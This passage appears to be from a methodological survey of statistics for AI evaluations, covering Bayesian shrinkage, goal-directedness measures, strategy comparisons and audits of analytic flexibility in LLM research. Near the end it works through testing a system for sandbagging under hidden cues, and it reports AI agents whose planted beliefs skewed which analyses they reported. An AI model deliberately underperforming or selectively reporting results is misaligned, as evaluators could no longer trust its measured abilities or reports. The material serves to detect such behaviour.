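*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies this approach to AI evaluations. In the data, repeated answers are grouped by question, questions by subject area, and subject areas by domain, such as coding. The framework estimates success rates at all levels together, on the log-odds scale, so a result in one area informs the estimates for related ones. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results each, and state that it needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons.

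One of their examples estimates the success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, from 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates are 47% (with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%) and 84% (83% to 85%). They infer a difference when two intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise estimates, this requires a z of at least 2.8, or a p-value below about 0.006, so the rule is itself stricter than the usual 0.05 threshold. They also call two models equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other. This is harder to defend, because a wide interval can contain a narrow one simply because the evaluator collected little data.

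HiBayES compares statistical models with the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), an estimate of how well a fitted model would predict new data. On the log scale it is

Σ ln(average probability of each observation) − Σ (variance of its log probability)

where the averages and variances are taken over the posterior, and the second sum is a penalty for flexibility. A Bayes factor instead averages over the prior, and the two methods can disagree. For the 60 picks in Example A, the null scores −69.3. A free rate with a uniform prior scores −67.3 minus a penalty of 1.0, or −68.3. WAIC therefore prefers the model with a preference by 1.0, while the Bayes factor of 0.91 slightly favours the null.

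In large samples, adding one unnecessary parameter to a model improves its WAIC score whenever z² exceeds 2, which happens 16% of the time under the null. An evaluator who adds ten unrelated parameters one at a time and keeps the best-scoring model will reject a true null about 82% of the time. Shrinkage within each model does not correct for this search.

### When shrinkage fails

Shrinkage works poorly with few groups because the model has to estimate τ from the differences between them. A simple method estimates τ² as the variance of the observed results minus σ². With three groups that don't differ at all, the estimated τ has a 14% chance of being at least as large as the standard error, in which case the model removes at most half of the apparent differences. If the groups do differ, with τ equal to the standard error, the estimate has a 39% chance of being zero, in which case the model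 removes all of the differences. With fifty groups, the two probabilities are below 0.01% and about 0.1%.

HiBayES averages over τ instead of using a single estimate, but with few groups the result depends heavily on the prior for τ. In the example with coding and reasoning, the prior peaks at zero and has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which implies that the two success rates are typically only a few percentage points apart. The observed difference was 37 points, and with thousands of questions the data outweighed the prior. If the system had instead answered 9 of 20 coding questions and 17 of 20 reasoning questions correctly, the same prior would have put both estimates near 64%, about two points apart. A prior that is harmless in a large evaluation can therefore hide a large difference in the small evaluations for which HiBayES is intended. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data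 from the prior before the analysis, which would expose this problem.

A single real effect among many nulls, as in Example B, is the hardest case for a model that assumes normally distributed effects. Suppose one phrase has z = 3 and the other forty-nine vary only as expected by chance. The variance of the fifty results is then about 1.16, so τ² is about 0.16 and s is 0.14. The model shrinks the estimate for the trigger from 3 to about 0.5, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.2. It would shrink even an unmistakable trigger with z = 6 to about 2.5.

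This happens because the assumed distribution is normal, and a normal distribution with a small spread gives large effects almost no probability. A better choice for hidden triggers is a mixture in which most phrases have no effect and a few have a large one. The equal-weight average in Example B, which gave the phrase with z = 3 a probability of about 55%, is a simple version of this mixture.

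## Model comparisons that attribute goals or strategies to AI systems

Researchers who attribute a goal or strategy to an AI system usually write down several models of its behaviour and ask which best fits its recorded choices. Each comparison has a null, a list of alternatives, a way of scoring the list and a prior, even if the researchers don't use those words. The score may be a maximum, a maximum with a penalty for free parameters, or an average, as in a Bayes factor.

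### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's construction, and works well for a falling stone. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works well for a chess opponent. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when cold" and the goal "keep the room at this temperature" describe it about equally simply.

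Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this distinction into a Bayes factor. The null is a device, which maps inputs to outputs, and the alternative is an agent, which acts to reach a goal. Each side is a weighted mixture of many specific models. If D is the average probability of the observed path over all devices, and G its average over all agents, then at even prior odds

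P(agent | path) = G / (G + D)

In their test, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts. In each context, all ways of dividing probability among the four moves have equal prior density. The probability of a move is therefore the number of times it has already occurred in that context, plus 1, divided by the number of visits plus 4. If a context comes up k times and the move is always the same, the device mixture gives that record a probability of

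6 / [(k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)]

An agent pursues one balloon, and each balloon has a weight of 1/4. At every step the agent makes one of the best moves towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε, and some other move with probability ε. The prior on ε is uniform. If there is one best move at each step and the system makes it T times in a row, the probability of the path given that balloon is 1/(T + 1). For ten steps this is 1/11, while the probability of the same path under random moves is about one in a million.

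The next table gives the negative log probability of each path, so lower numbers mean a better fit. The odds follow from the difference between the two columns.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Turning at every wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 10¹¹ to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
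| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another (goal fixed) | 64.49 | 92.14 | 10¹² to 1 for a device |
| The same path (goal may change) | 64.49 | 30.30 | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

(For the wall-following path, the posterior that Orseau and colleagues print implies odds of only about 30 million to 1. It doesn't match their two likelihoods, but both favour a device.)

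For the path that changes direction, the conclusion depends on the prior over goals. If the agent must keep one goal throughout, the comparison favors a device. When Orseau and colleagues allow the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), it favors an agent. Picking the better of these two agent models after seeing the path would overstate the evidence by a factor of at most two, which is negligible here. A more serious worry, which they do not raise, is that they did not let devices change their rules in the same way. A device that changes its rule halfway might also have fitted the path well.

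The random path has a similar complication, because a model that gives all four moves equal probability scores 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either mixture. Random movement is a special case of a device, so the device mixture includes it but gives it little weight. The odds of 12 to 1 mostly measure how much prior weight each mixture puts close to random movement, and they provide little evidence about agency.

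Because there are only four fixed goals, using the best one instead of the average over all four could raise an agent's score by a factor of at most 4, which would not change any verdict in the table.

Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that covers all computable devices and goals, in which the weight of each halves with every additional bit needed to describe it. Devices and agents then become hard to tell apart, because a device may contain a program that simulates an agent, and the simulator adds only a fixed number of bits to the device's description. Penalising devices for computation time avoids this, but it can make everything look like an agent, since the computation agents use for planning isn't penalised. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a steeper penalty on complicated goals, but they describe the final probability as subjective, and no data determine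 the size of that penalty.

### Policies sampled with and without rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also use an average, but over a much larger set of goals. They work with policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each state of an environment. One sampling scheme draws a policy at random. Another draws a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

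G(π) = P(π | random reward, then optimise) / P(π | random policy)

The numerator averages over reward functions, so G is a Bayes factor with random behaviour as the null hypothesis. A third scheme rewards only some states or transitions, which should favour policies that plan far ahead. Xu and Rivera also compare this scheme with the other two.

A classifier can be used to estimate G without calculating it directly. The classifier is trained to tell apart equal numbers of policies generated under two schemes. At these even prior odds, its probability p gives an estimate of G as p/(1 − p). In 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could go on to reach.

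Because G is an average against a simple null, random policies would reach a G of 10 at most 10% of the time if the evaluator could calculate G exactly. This guarantee does not cover the classifier's estimate. The choice of null is a bigger limitation. Random policies often stay put, so a mechanical rule such as "never stay in the same place" would probably raise the score without any goal, though this is an inference from the features Xu and Rivera report. The triangle running in circles illustrates the problem, because its path looks nothing like random movement but a simple device explains it far better than an agent does.

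Xu and Rivera's experiment with a language model bears less directly on goals. They trained copies of Llama 2, a 2023 model, on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations ranked them in the right order on a second data set. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as an analogue of sparse reward and call the evidence preliminary. It shows that a classifier can recognise one kind of training from a model's activations, but not that the model has a goal.

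### The best-fitting utility function

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a maximum. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The null is again random choice. For a given utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, the alternatives are decision-makers who pursue U with different degrees of consistency β. Each is as random as possible for the amount of utility it achieves. MEG is the improvement in predictive accuracy over random choice at the best β:

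MEG(U) = max over β of E[ Σ ln P(choice | U, β) − ln(1/number of options) ]

where the sum runs over the system's choices. In their example, a mouse moves towards cheese 80% of the time when it can go left or right. Its MEG is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2, or 0.19. Certain success would give ln 2, or 0.69, and random movement gives 0.

If U is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the largest MEG over a class of utility functions. They don't assign prior weights to these functions or subtract a penalty for the size of the class. When MEG is estimated from recorded choices, it is the logarithm of the best score, divided by the number of choices. For the 60 picks in Example A, the estimate is 0.0201 per choice, which is ln 7.49 divided by 100.

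MacDermott and colleagues describe an estimate from recorded behaviour as unbiased. This holds for one fixed decision-maker, but not when β is chosen to maximise the estimate on the same record. With 100 random two-way choices, the true value is 0 but the estimate averages about 0.005, because twice the log of the best score has a mean of about 1. Searching over U as well can only increase this bias. There is no such bias when the evaluator knows the policy exactly, as in their experiments, because a truly random policy has a MEG of 0 for every utility function.

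The experiments use a grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the system towards it. They compare MEG for the environment's built-in reward with the largest MEG that a small neural network could find over all utility functions of the system's position.

| Policy | MEG for the built-in reward | Largest MEG found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal region of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
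| Optimal, goal region of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random deviation rate of 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random deviation rate of 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random deviation rate of 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

When the goal region grows to four squares, reaching it becomes easier and is weaker evidence of a goal. But the largest MEG stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest of those squares, so a narrower goal fits it better. The goal with the largest MEG is therefore not the one for which the policy was optimal. In the first row, the search should have found at least 37.8 if the network could represent the built-in reward, so it probably stopped at a local peak. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm gives only a lower bound.

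They also recognise that an unrestricted search is meaningless. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. For 100 two-way choices the maximum is 100 ln 2, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, the same ratio as for Barnard's rival to every null in Example A. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. They instead define utility over other variables, such as positions, and mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. Changing the variables limits the class but does not correct for a search within it.

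### Adding goals to the list

A small case shows how the length of the list affects each kind of score. A system walks through a maze with six forks, each offering left or right, and ends in one of 64 rooms. The null is a random turn at each fork. Under the alternative, the system wants to reach a particular room and takes the right turn at each fork with probability 0.9. If its path agrees with the route to that room at m forks, the likelihood ratio is

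1.8ᵐ × 0.2⁶⁻ᵐ

which is 34 for the room it reaches, 3.8 for a room one turn away and 0.42 for a room two turns away.

Four rooms contain balloons, and the evaluator lists these as possible goals. The system ends in an empty room, and its path agrees with the routes to the balloons at four, three, three and two forks. The evaluator then considers longer lists:

| Possible goals | Best score | Equal-weight Bayes factor |
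|---|---|---|
| The four rooms with balloons | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| All 64 rooms | 34 | 1.00 |
| The four rooms, plus the room the system reached | 34 | 6.9 |

With four goals, both scores favour the null. With all 64, the best score gives a 97% probability of a goal at even prior odds, but it would do so for any path, since every path ends at one of them. The average rises to exactly 1 whatever the system does, because the 64 ratios always add up to (1.8 + 0.2)⁶, or 64, so averaging still gives no evidence of a goal. Averaging also fails with the third list, because the evaluator added a goal after seeing the path.

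Because the Bayes factor averaged over all 64 rooms is 1 for every path, one walk cannot provide evidence of a goal if any room might be the target. If the system ends a second walk in the same room, the average rises to 3.28⁶/64, or 19.5. A random walker would end in the same room again only once in 64 attempts. But a device that always turns left, right, left would also return to the same room, so the evaluator would have to start the system from a different place to distinguish a goal from a fixed sequence of turns.

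### The objection that goals depend on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) objects that no such comparison can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model would give a different score.

Rajcic and Søgaard's most important argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, protein, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. For any goal that consists of several conditions, there is a similar goal with one more condition, and behaviour that fits one often fits the other. They think that resolving this ambiguity would need exact definitions of goals, which are impractical outside toy examples.

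Two goals that predict the same behaviour have a Bayes factor of 1, so their relative probability stays where the prior put it. This supports the objection, but only for the tests already run. Replacing the cheese with another food would separate some of the rival goals. If two goals predict a result differently, that result would shift every observer who gave both some prior probability towards the same goal. Finer distinctions would always remain to be tested, but an evaluator does not need to settle all of them.

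Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are less convincing. In one, a grid has no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. They argue that the definition then makes any agent goal-directed towards things it cannot influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 for any utility function the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this proof and reply that 0 is then also the highest possible value, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That seems harmless, because a score of 0 gives an evaluator no reason to attribute a goal to the system. In another example, a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. This case also scores 0, provided that the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up.

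Their argument about several agents is stronger. MEG models one decision-maker in an environment that does not respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best action depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become intractable. An evaluator who ignores the second mouse omits the true explanation from the models being compared.

Rajcic and Søgaard also question attempts to find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear probe did better than chance. They conclude that different weights can implement the same goal, though they concede the choice of probe may have caused the failure. The experiment used raw weights, so it doesn't directly contradict Xu and Rivera, whose classifier used activations.

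Many researchers would accept that goals are elusive in theory and still find the measures useful in practice. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss this reply and are open to it, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. Orseau and colleagues had already built the observer into their definition, and MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence a set of variables provides about a goal. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper implies, and is mostly about how far anyone can rely on the prior and the list.

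### More variants on one side

Other comparisons concern strategies instead of goals. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested whether nine language models combine their input with prior expectations, as people do. They used tasks from the psychology of perception, such as estimating the ratio of two line lengths from text, an image or both.

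The null is a linear observer, whose answer is a straight-line function of the true value. The alternatives are Bayesian observers. A static one averages the true value x with a fixed prior expectation, and a sequential one updates its expectation after every trial. Ma and colleagues score each version with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which is 2k − 2 ln L̂ for a version with k free parameters and maximum likelihood L̂. They then compare the two sides in three steps:

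1. Separate the versions that use a logarithmic scale from those that do not.
2. Within each group, keep the best Bayesian version and the best linear version, and convert each AIC into a weight, exp(−AIC/2).
3. Average the weights over the two groups and report the Bayesian side's share of the total.

The score is therefore a penalised maximum, averaged over a small number of groups. Ma and colleagues keep only the best version so that a side does not lose by including many weak ones. They say that weighting the groups equally stops a side from winning merely because it has more versions, but this only protects against unequal numbers of groups, not unequal numbers of versions within a group. Only the Bayesian side has sequential versions and versions with a final adjustment. If both Bayesian observers have versions with and without the adjustment, each group has four Bayesian versions and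 one linear version.

A calculation shows the possible effect. Suppose the linear observer is correct, and each rival adds one useless parameter to it. A rival beats the linear observer on AIC, as it would on WAIC, when its z² exceeds 2, and reaches odds of 3 to 1 when z² exceeds 4.2. If the rivals are independent, the chances that the best of them does so are:

| Number of rivals | Wrong side wins | Wrong side reaches 3 to 1 |
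|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 82% | 34% |

The AIC penalty corrects for each rival's extra parameter but not for choosing among the rivals. Dividing the best of four weights by four lowers the 50% figure to 11%. The versions in the study overlap, so the inflation there is probably smaller than in the table.

The overlap creates another problem. In any one session, the static Bayesian observer predicts

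w·x + (1 − w)·μ

where μ is the prior expectation and w lies between 0 and 1. This is a straight line, so a linear observer can make exactly the same predictions. If the responses follow a line with a slope between 0 and 1, the two versions fit equally well, and the Bayesian share can't fall below 50% (or 27%, if AIC charges the static observer for one more parameter). This limit is an inference from the formulas and not something Ma and colleagues report. They do note that the linear observer captures simple habits, such as drifting towards an anchor, and they do not rest their case on how well the models fit a single condition.

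The main evidence is the Bayesian consistency score, which tests predictions made in advance. Five changes to each task, such as blurring the image or giving the range of earlier values, should make a Bayesian rely more on prior expectations. A shift in that direction scores +1, and a shift the other way scores −1. Totals over three tasks can range from −15 to 15. GPT-5 Mini scored about 11.9, Llama 4 Maverick 10.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.7, and all nine models had positive totals. If each shift were a coin flip, a total of 11 or more would occur 0.4% of the time for one model and 3% of the time for the best of nine, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the top scores. However, one of the five changes is an instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer, and a model could gain a point from it just by following instructions.

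The study also shows that an accurate system may not use the strategy that its accuracy suggests. In a task about distances in a maze, GPT-5 Mini had an error of 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images. If these errors behave like standard deviations, the best weight for the image is 0.01²/(0.01² + 0.2²), or about 0.25%. Yet when the model had both the text and the image, the image noticeably affected its answers.

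### Compromise between language-model agents

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) fitted three strategies to the choices of 764 people and 800 agents based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each participant chose among nine numbered locations, with higher numbers offering a larger reward but a greater risk of attack by a predator. They played 120 rounds alone and then 60 in pairs, where the midpoint of the two choices determined the result for both. Okada and colleagues gave the agents cautious, neutral or bold personas to create differences in attitude.

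The null is an "as-if-individual" strategy with three parameters, which ignores the partner. The two alternatives have four. In the social-influence strategy, having a partner changes the agent's attitude to risk. In the other-regarding strategy, the value of a location is

w × (closeness to the partner's expected choice) + (1 − w) × (the agent's own preference)

when the social weight w is positive. When w is negative, the agent moves away from its partner. Okada and colleagues looked for the best parameters with a grid search in three stages, each finer than the last, and compared the results by BIC.

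| Strategy | Humans best fitted | Agents best fitted | Agents' mean BIC above the other-regarding strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-regarding | 68% | 53% | – |
| Social influence | 21% | 29% | 18.6 |
| As-if-individual | 11% | 18% | 33.7 |

The score is the maximum likelihood with BIC's penalty applied. To improve it, a fourth parameter has to raise the maximum likelihood by a factor of more than √180, or 13.4, if all 180 choices count as observations. But the social weight affects only the 60 choices made in pairs, and counting only those would lower the factor to 7.7. The grid's thousands of points are not a serious problem, because neighbouring values make similar predictions, as in Example A. The penalty does not help to choose between the two social strategies, because they have the same number of parameters.

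A mean BIC gap of 18.6 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 11,000, but almost half of the agents fit one of the other strategies better. Large gaps for some agents must therefore account for much of the average.

The label "other-regarding" also covers behavior other than compromise. About 25% of the agents had a negative social weight in this model, which means the best fit moved them away from their partners. Another 17% had a weight of exactly zero, which makes the strategy identical to the null. Among people, 18% had a negative weight and 5% had a weight of zero. The average weight was 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people.

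Okada and colleagues also report that the human benchmark was sensitive to details of the fitting. The published human data used different formats for the likelihoods of the two rival strategies. When they recalculated everything in one format, the share of people best fitted by the other-regarding strategy fell from 90% to 68%. This 22-point drop is larger than the 15-point difference between people and agents.

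The same strategy ranked first in both groups, but the comparison missed an important difference between them. In a separate regression, people moved closer when they were far from their partner and responded to the partner's previous move. Agents responded about a fifth as strongly to distance and showed no detectable response to the previous move. None of the three strategies includes such step-by-step reciprocity, so comparing them could not have revealed it.

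### Protected exceedance probability

Okada and colleagues count winners, which gives a narrow win as much influence as an overwhelming one. Adding up the log Bayes factors of all participants can instead let one extreme result outweigh all the others. If nine runs of a system each favour strategy A by 5 to 1 and a tenth favours B by 100 million to 1, the combined evidence favours B by 51 to 1. This is the right answer if the same strategy produced all ten runs, but not if different runs can use different strategies.

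A random-effects comparison allows different runs to use different strategies. It treats the proportions of runs that use each strategy as unknown, usually with a uniform prior, and estimates them from the marginal likelihoods of all the runs. The exceedance probability of a strategy is the posterior probability that it is more common than every other strategy on the list. These probabilities always add up to 1, even if all the strategies are equally common and the differences in the data are due to chance.

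Lionel Rigoux and colleagues introduced a correction for this in 2014. They add a null hypothesis that all K strategies are equally common. If P₀ is its posterior probability, then

protected exceedance probability = (1 − P₀) × exceedance probability + P₀/K

Suppose an evaluator compares three strategies on 30 runs, and the best strategy is clear for each run. The counts are 14, 9 and 7, so the exceedance probability of the first strategy is 81%. But the counts are about four times as probable if the strategies are equally common as they are under the uniform prior on the proportions, so at even prior odds P₀ is 80%. The protected probability is then 0.20 × 81% + 0.80/3, or 43%, not far above the 33% that each strategy would have with no data. With 300 runs in the same proportions, the exceedance and protected probabilities would both be above 99%.

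Even a very high protected exceedance probability only means that a strategy is the most common one on the list. The other-regarding strategy is the best fit for only 53% of the 800 agents of Okada and colleagues, but its protected exceedance probability would be almost 100% if the best strategy for each agent were certain.

The result also depends on how finely the list divides the strategies. If the evaluator in the example splits the first strategy into two similar versions that account for seven runs each, the second strategy becomes the most common, with nine. Splitting a strategy therefore makes it less likely to come out ahead in this method, but more likely to do so in a comparison of maxima. The evaluator can avoid the problem by adding up the proportions for related versions before comparing strategies, provided that the prior gives each group of versions the same total weight.

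### Testing for deliberate underperformance

An evaluator may also suspect a system of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. A bandit task is a simple setting for a test. The system chooses repeatedly between options with different average payoffs and has to learn which is better. Suppose that, from earlier runs, the evaluator knows that the system picks the better of two options 80% of the time once it has learned. This rate is the null. The alternative, fixed in advance, is that it now aims for 60%. After y better choices in n, the likelihood ratio is

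0.75ʸ × 2ⁿ⁻ʸ

The evaluator announces sandbagging if the ratio reaches 10. The exact error rates are:

| Number of choices | False alarms if the rate is 80% | Missed cases if the rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.7% | 42% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 4% |

Both errors fall as the number of choices grows.

If the evaluator does not know the target rate and searches all rates below 80%, the false alarm rate after 100 choices rises from 0.3% to 1.1%. This increase is mild, as in Example A, but searching over conditions increases false alarms far more, as in Example B. Suppose the system might sandbag only when one of twenty cues is present, and the evaluator tests each cue with 25 separate choices. If the system never sandbags, the highest of the twenty ratios still reaches 10 in about 30% of searches.

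Averaging the twenty ratios lowers the false alarm rate to about 1%, but a real cue must then reach a ratio of about 200 on its own. With 25 choices per cue, this happens only about 15% of the time. With 100 choices per cue, or 2,000 in total, it happens about 87% of the time, so the evaluator can search twenty cues and still usually find the right one.

More choices from the same task would not establish intent, because a system that has become less capable, or that finds the new version of the task harder, may also pick the better option 60% of the time. If these explanations predict the same rate as sandbagging, the likelihood ratio between them and sandbagging is 1 however many choices the evaluator collects. To separate them, the evaluator needs a condition in which they predict different results, such as a version of the task that gives the system no reason to hide its ability.

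## Audits of how AI evaluations are searched and reported

Published papers seldom list all the alternatives the researchers tried, so auditors repeat studies under many reasonable settings and see how much the conclusions change. This measures how much researchers could change a conclusion by searching through settings, not how often they do so. Most audits so far cover studies that use language models as tools, for example to label texts, rather than studies of the models' own behaviour.

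### Language models as measuring tools

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 large language models (LLMs) and five to seven prompts per task. In one task, the model decides whether sentences in British party manifestos take a left-wing or right-wing position on the economy. A researcher could use these labels to test whether one party is further to the right than another. Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 such hypotheses, once with human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher meant to mislead.

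Their overall error rate is

(false positives + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

The first rate covers hypotheses for which human labels show no significant difference, and the other two cover hypotheses for which they do. For a randomly chosen combination, the error rate was 31% with the largest models and 50% with the smallest. An analyst who always reported "no difference" without reading the texts would also have a 50% error rate. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer ones may do better.

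A deliberate search produces wrong conclusions far more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a significant difference, at least one of the 90 or more combinations per task produced a false positive. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it. Ninety independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time, so the 94.4% is little evidence about the quality of the models. The 31% is more informative because it involves no search.

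Both figures depend on taking the result from human labels as the truth, although Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that it is also an estimate. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the pair counts as an error even though the evidence is nearly the same. Error rates approached 70% for hypotheses with p-values close to 0.05. They also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some combinations on political ideology. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, so careful wording does little to prevent them.

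Human labels help more. When Baumann and colleagues used just 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections for the mixture reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Few researchers seem to take such precautions. Of 85 papers that recommended language models for labelling, 48 did not discuss validating them.

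### Preregistering for the next model

A researcher who preregisters a study commits publicly to its hypotheses and methods before collecting data. This offers weak protection when the study uses a language model, because anyone can run the model privately first and register whichever settings worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter version. Researchers settle the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they cannot tune prompts to that model before registering.

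Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect, using 20 models and 11 configurations. The configurations varied the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model received items singly or in batches. In the first task, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the true rate was presumably zero. In the second, they judged which of two consecutive food diaries had fewer calories, and should have picked the later day about half the time. The researchers counted a "hack" whenever the rate passed a fixed threshold, then checked whether the same configuration passed it on the next model.

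| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% | about 50% |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Valid combinations that passed it | 23 of 197 | 44 of 184 |
| Of these, passed again on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |

The protocol would therefore have stopped 74% of the hacks in the first task and 73% in the second. In their own preregistered run, six of the seven configurations that had passed the threshold on the last model before registration failed on the next one.

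The result for food diaries is weaker than it looks. Coin flips for each of the 100 pairs would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose this low threshold to make small shifts detectable, and they note that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59%. Only two of the 184 combinations reached that. Hacks that passed on one model also passed on the next 27% of the time, barely above the 24% pass rate for all combinations. Most of these hacks were probably noise, which a fresh sample would have shown.

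Hacks persisted more in the peer reviews, where they carried over about twice as often as the overall pass rate of 12% would predict. When models received ten reviews at a time with a high-temperature setting (more randomness in the output), three successive models labelled 3%, 3% and 11% of the reviews as AI-generated. A bias that successive models share would survive the protocol. The delay is modest, however. Someone registering on a random day during the period studied would have waited an average of about two weeks for the next eligible model.

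### Analyses run by AI agents

Researchers now also use AI agents to run whole analyses. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a data set and a question, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. Some agents received a short paragraph stating a pro-immigration belief and others an anti-immigration one. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result.

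The two groups of agents reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average. Among 42 human research teams that had analysed the same data, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.028. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes, and a gap of 0.008 remained between the agent groups. With no signal in the data, that gap must come from how the agents chose their analyses. The groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as the agents explored, and diverged further when each agent selected its final report.

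Reading the reports did not reveal the problem. Across four questions, an independent AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 reports. Three human experts checked each report in a subset of 40, and a majority passed 31 of them. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99. Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so almost anyone could afford such a search.

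As a remedy, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having many agents analyse the data and recording every result. Of the human teams' analyses, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' results and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%. These figures come closer than the others in this section to measuring selection in real research, but the excess over 5% could also arise if human teams made reasonable choices that agents rarely make. The pool of agents works like a parameter prior over analyses, so a different pool would give different m-values.

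### What carries over to a model's own behaviour

Two settings that disagree in a labelling task can't both be right, but they can both be right when the model is the subject of the study. A system may prefer the first option under one wording and the second under another, and the mistake is to report either as its general preference. The error rates that Baumann and colleagues report therefore don't apply directly to behavioural studies, except where a language model grades the transcripts and so is again used as a measuring tool.

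Experiments with AI agents also involve many choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the main ones: the model and its version, prompt wording, sampling settings, how often to retry, how to interpret answers, and what to do with refusals. To show their effect, Vaccaro tested language models under 2,430 specifications for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could select three models that happened to agree and present the agreement as a robustness check.

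A related audit covers "silicon samples", in which a model answers surveys in place of people. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated part of a published study with 66 alternative configurations. The correlation between the patterns in the model's answers and those in human answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. In a separate test of 252 configurations, those that did well on one measure of accuracy often did poorly on another, so no single configuration was best.

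Vaccaro proposes that researchers preregister experiments on AI agents using a template with these elements:

- the exact model version, settings and full text of every prompt
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
- rules for refusals and malformed answers, and the version and prompt of any model that grades the outputs
- how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, and whether those results shaped the hypotheses
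- which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory

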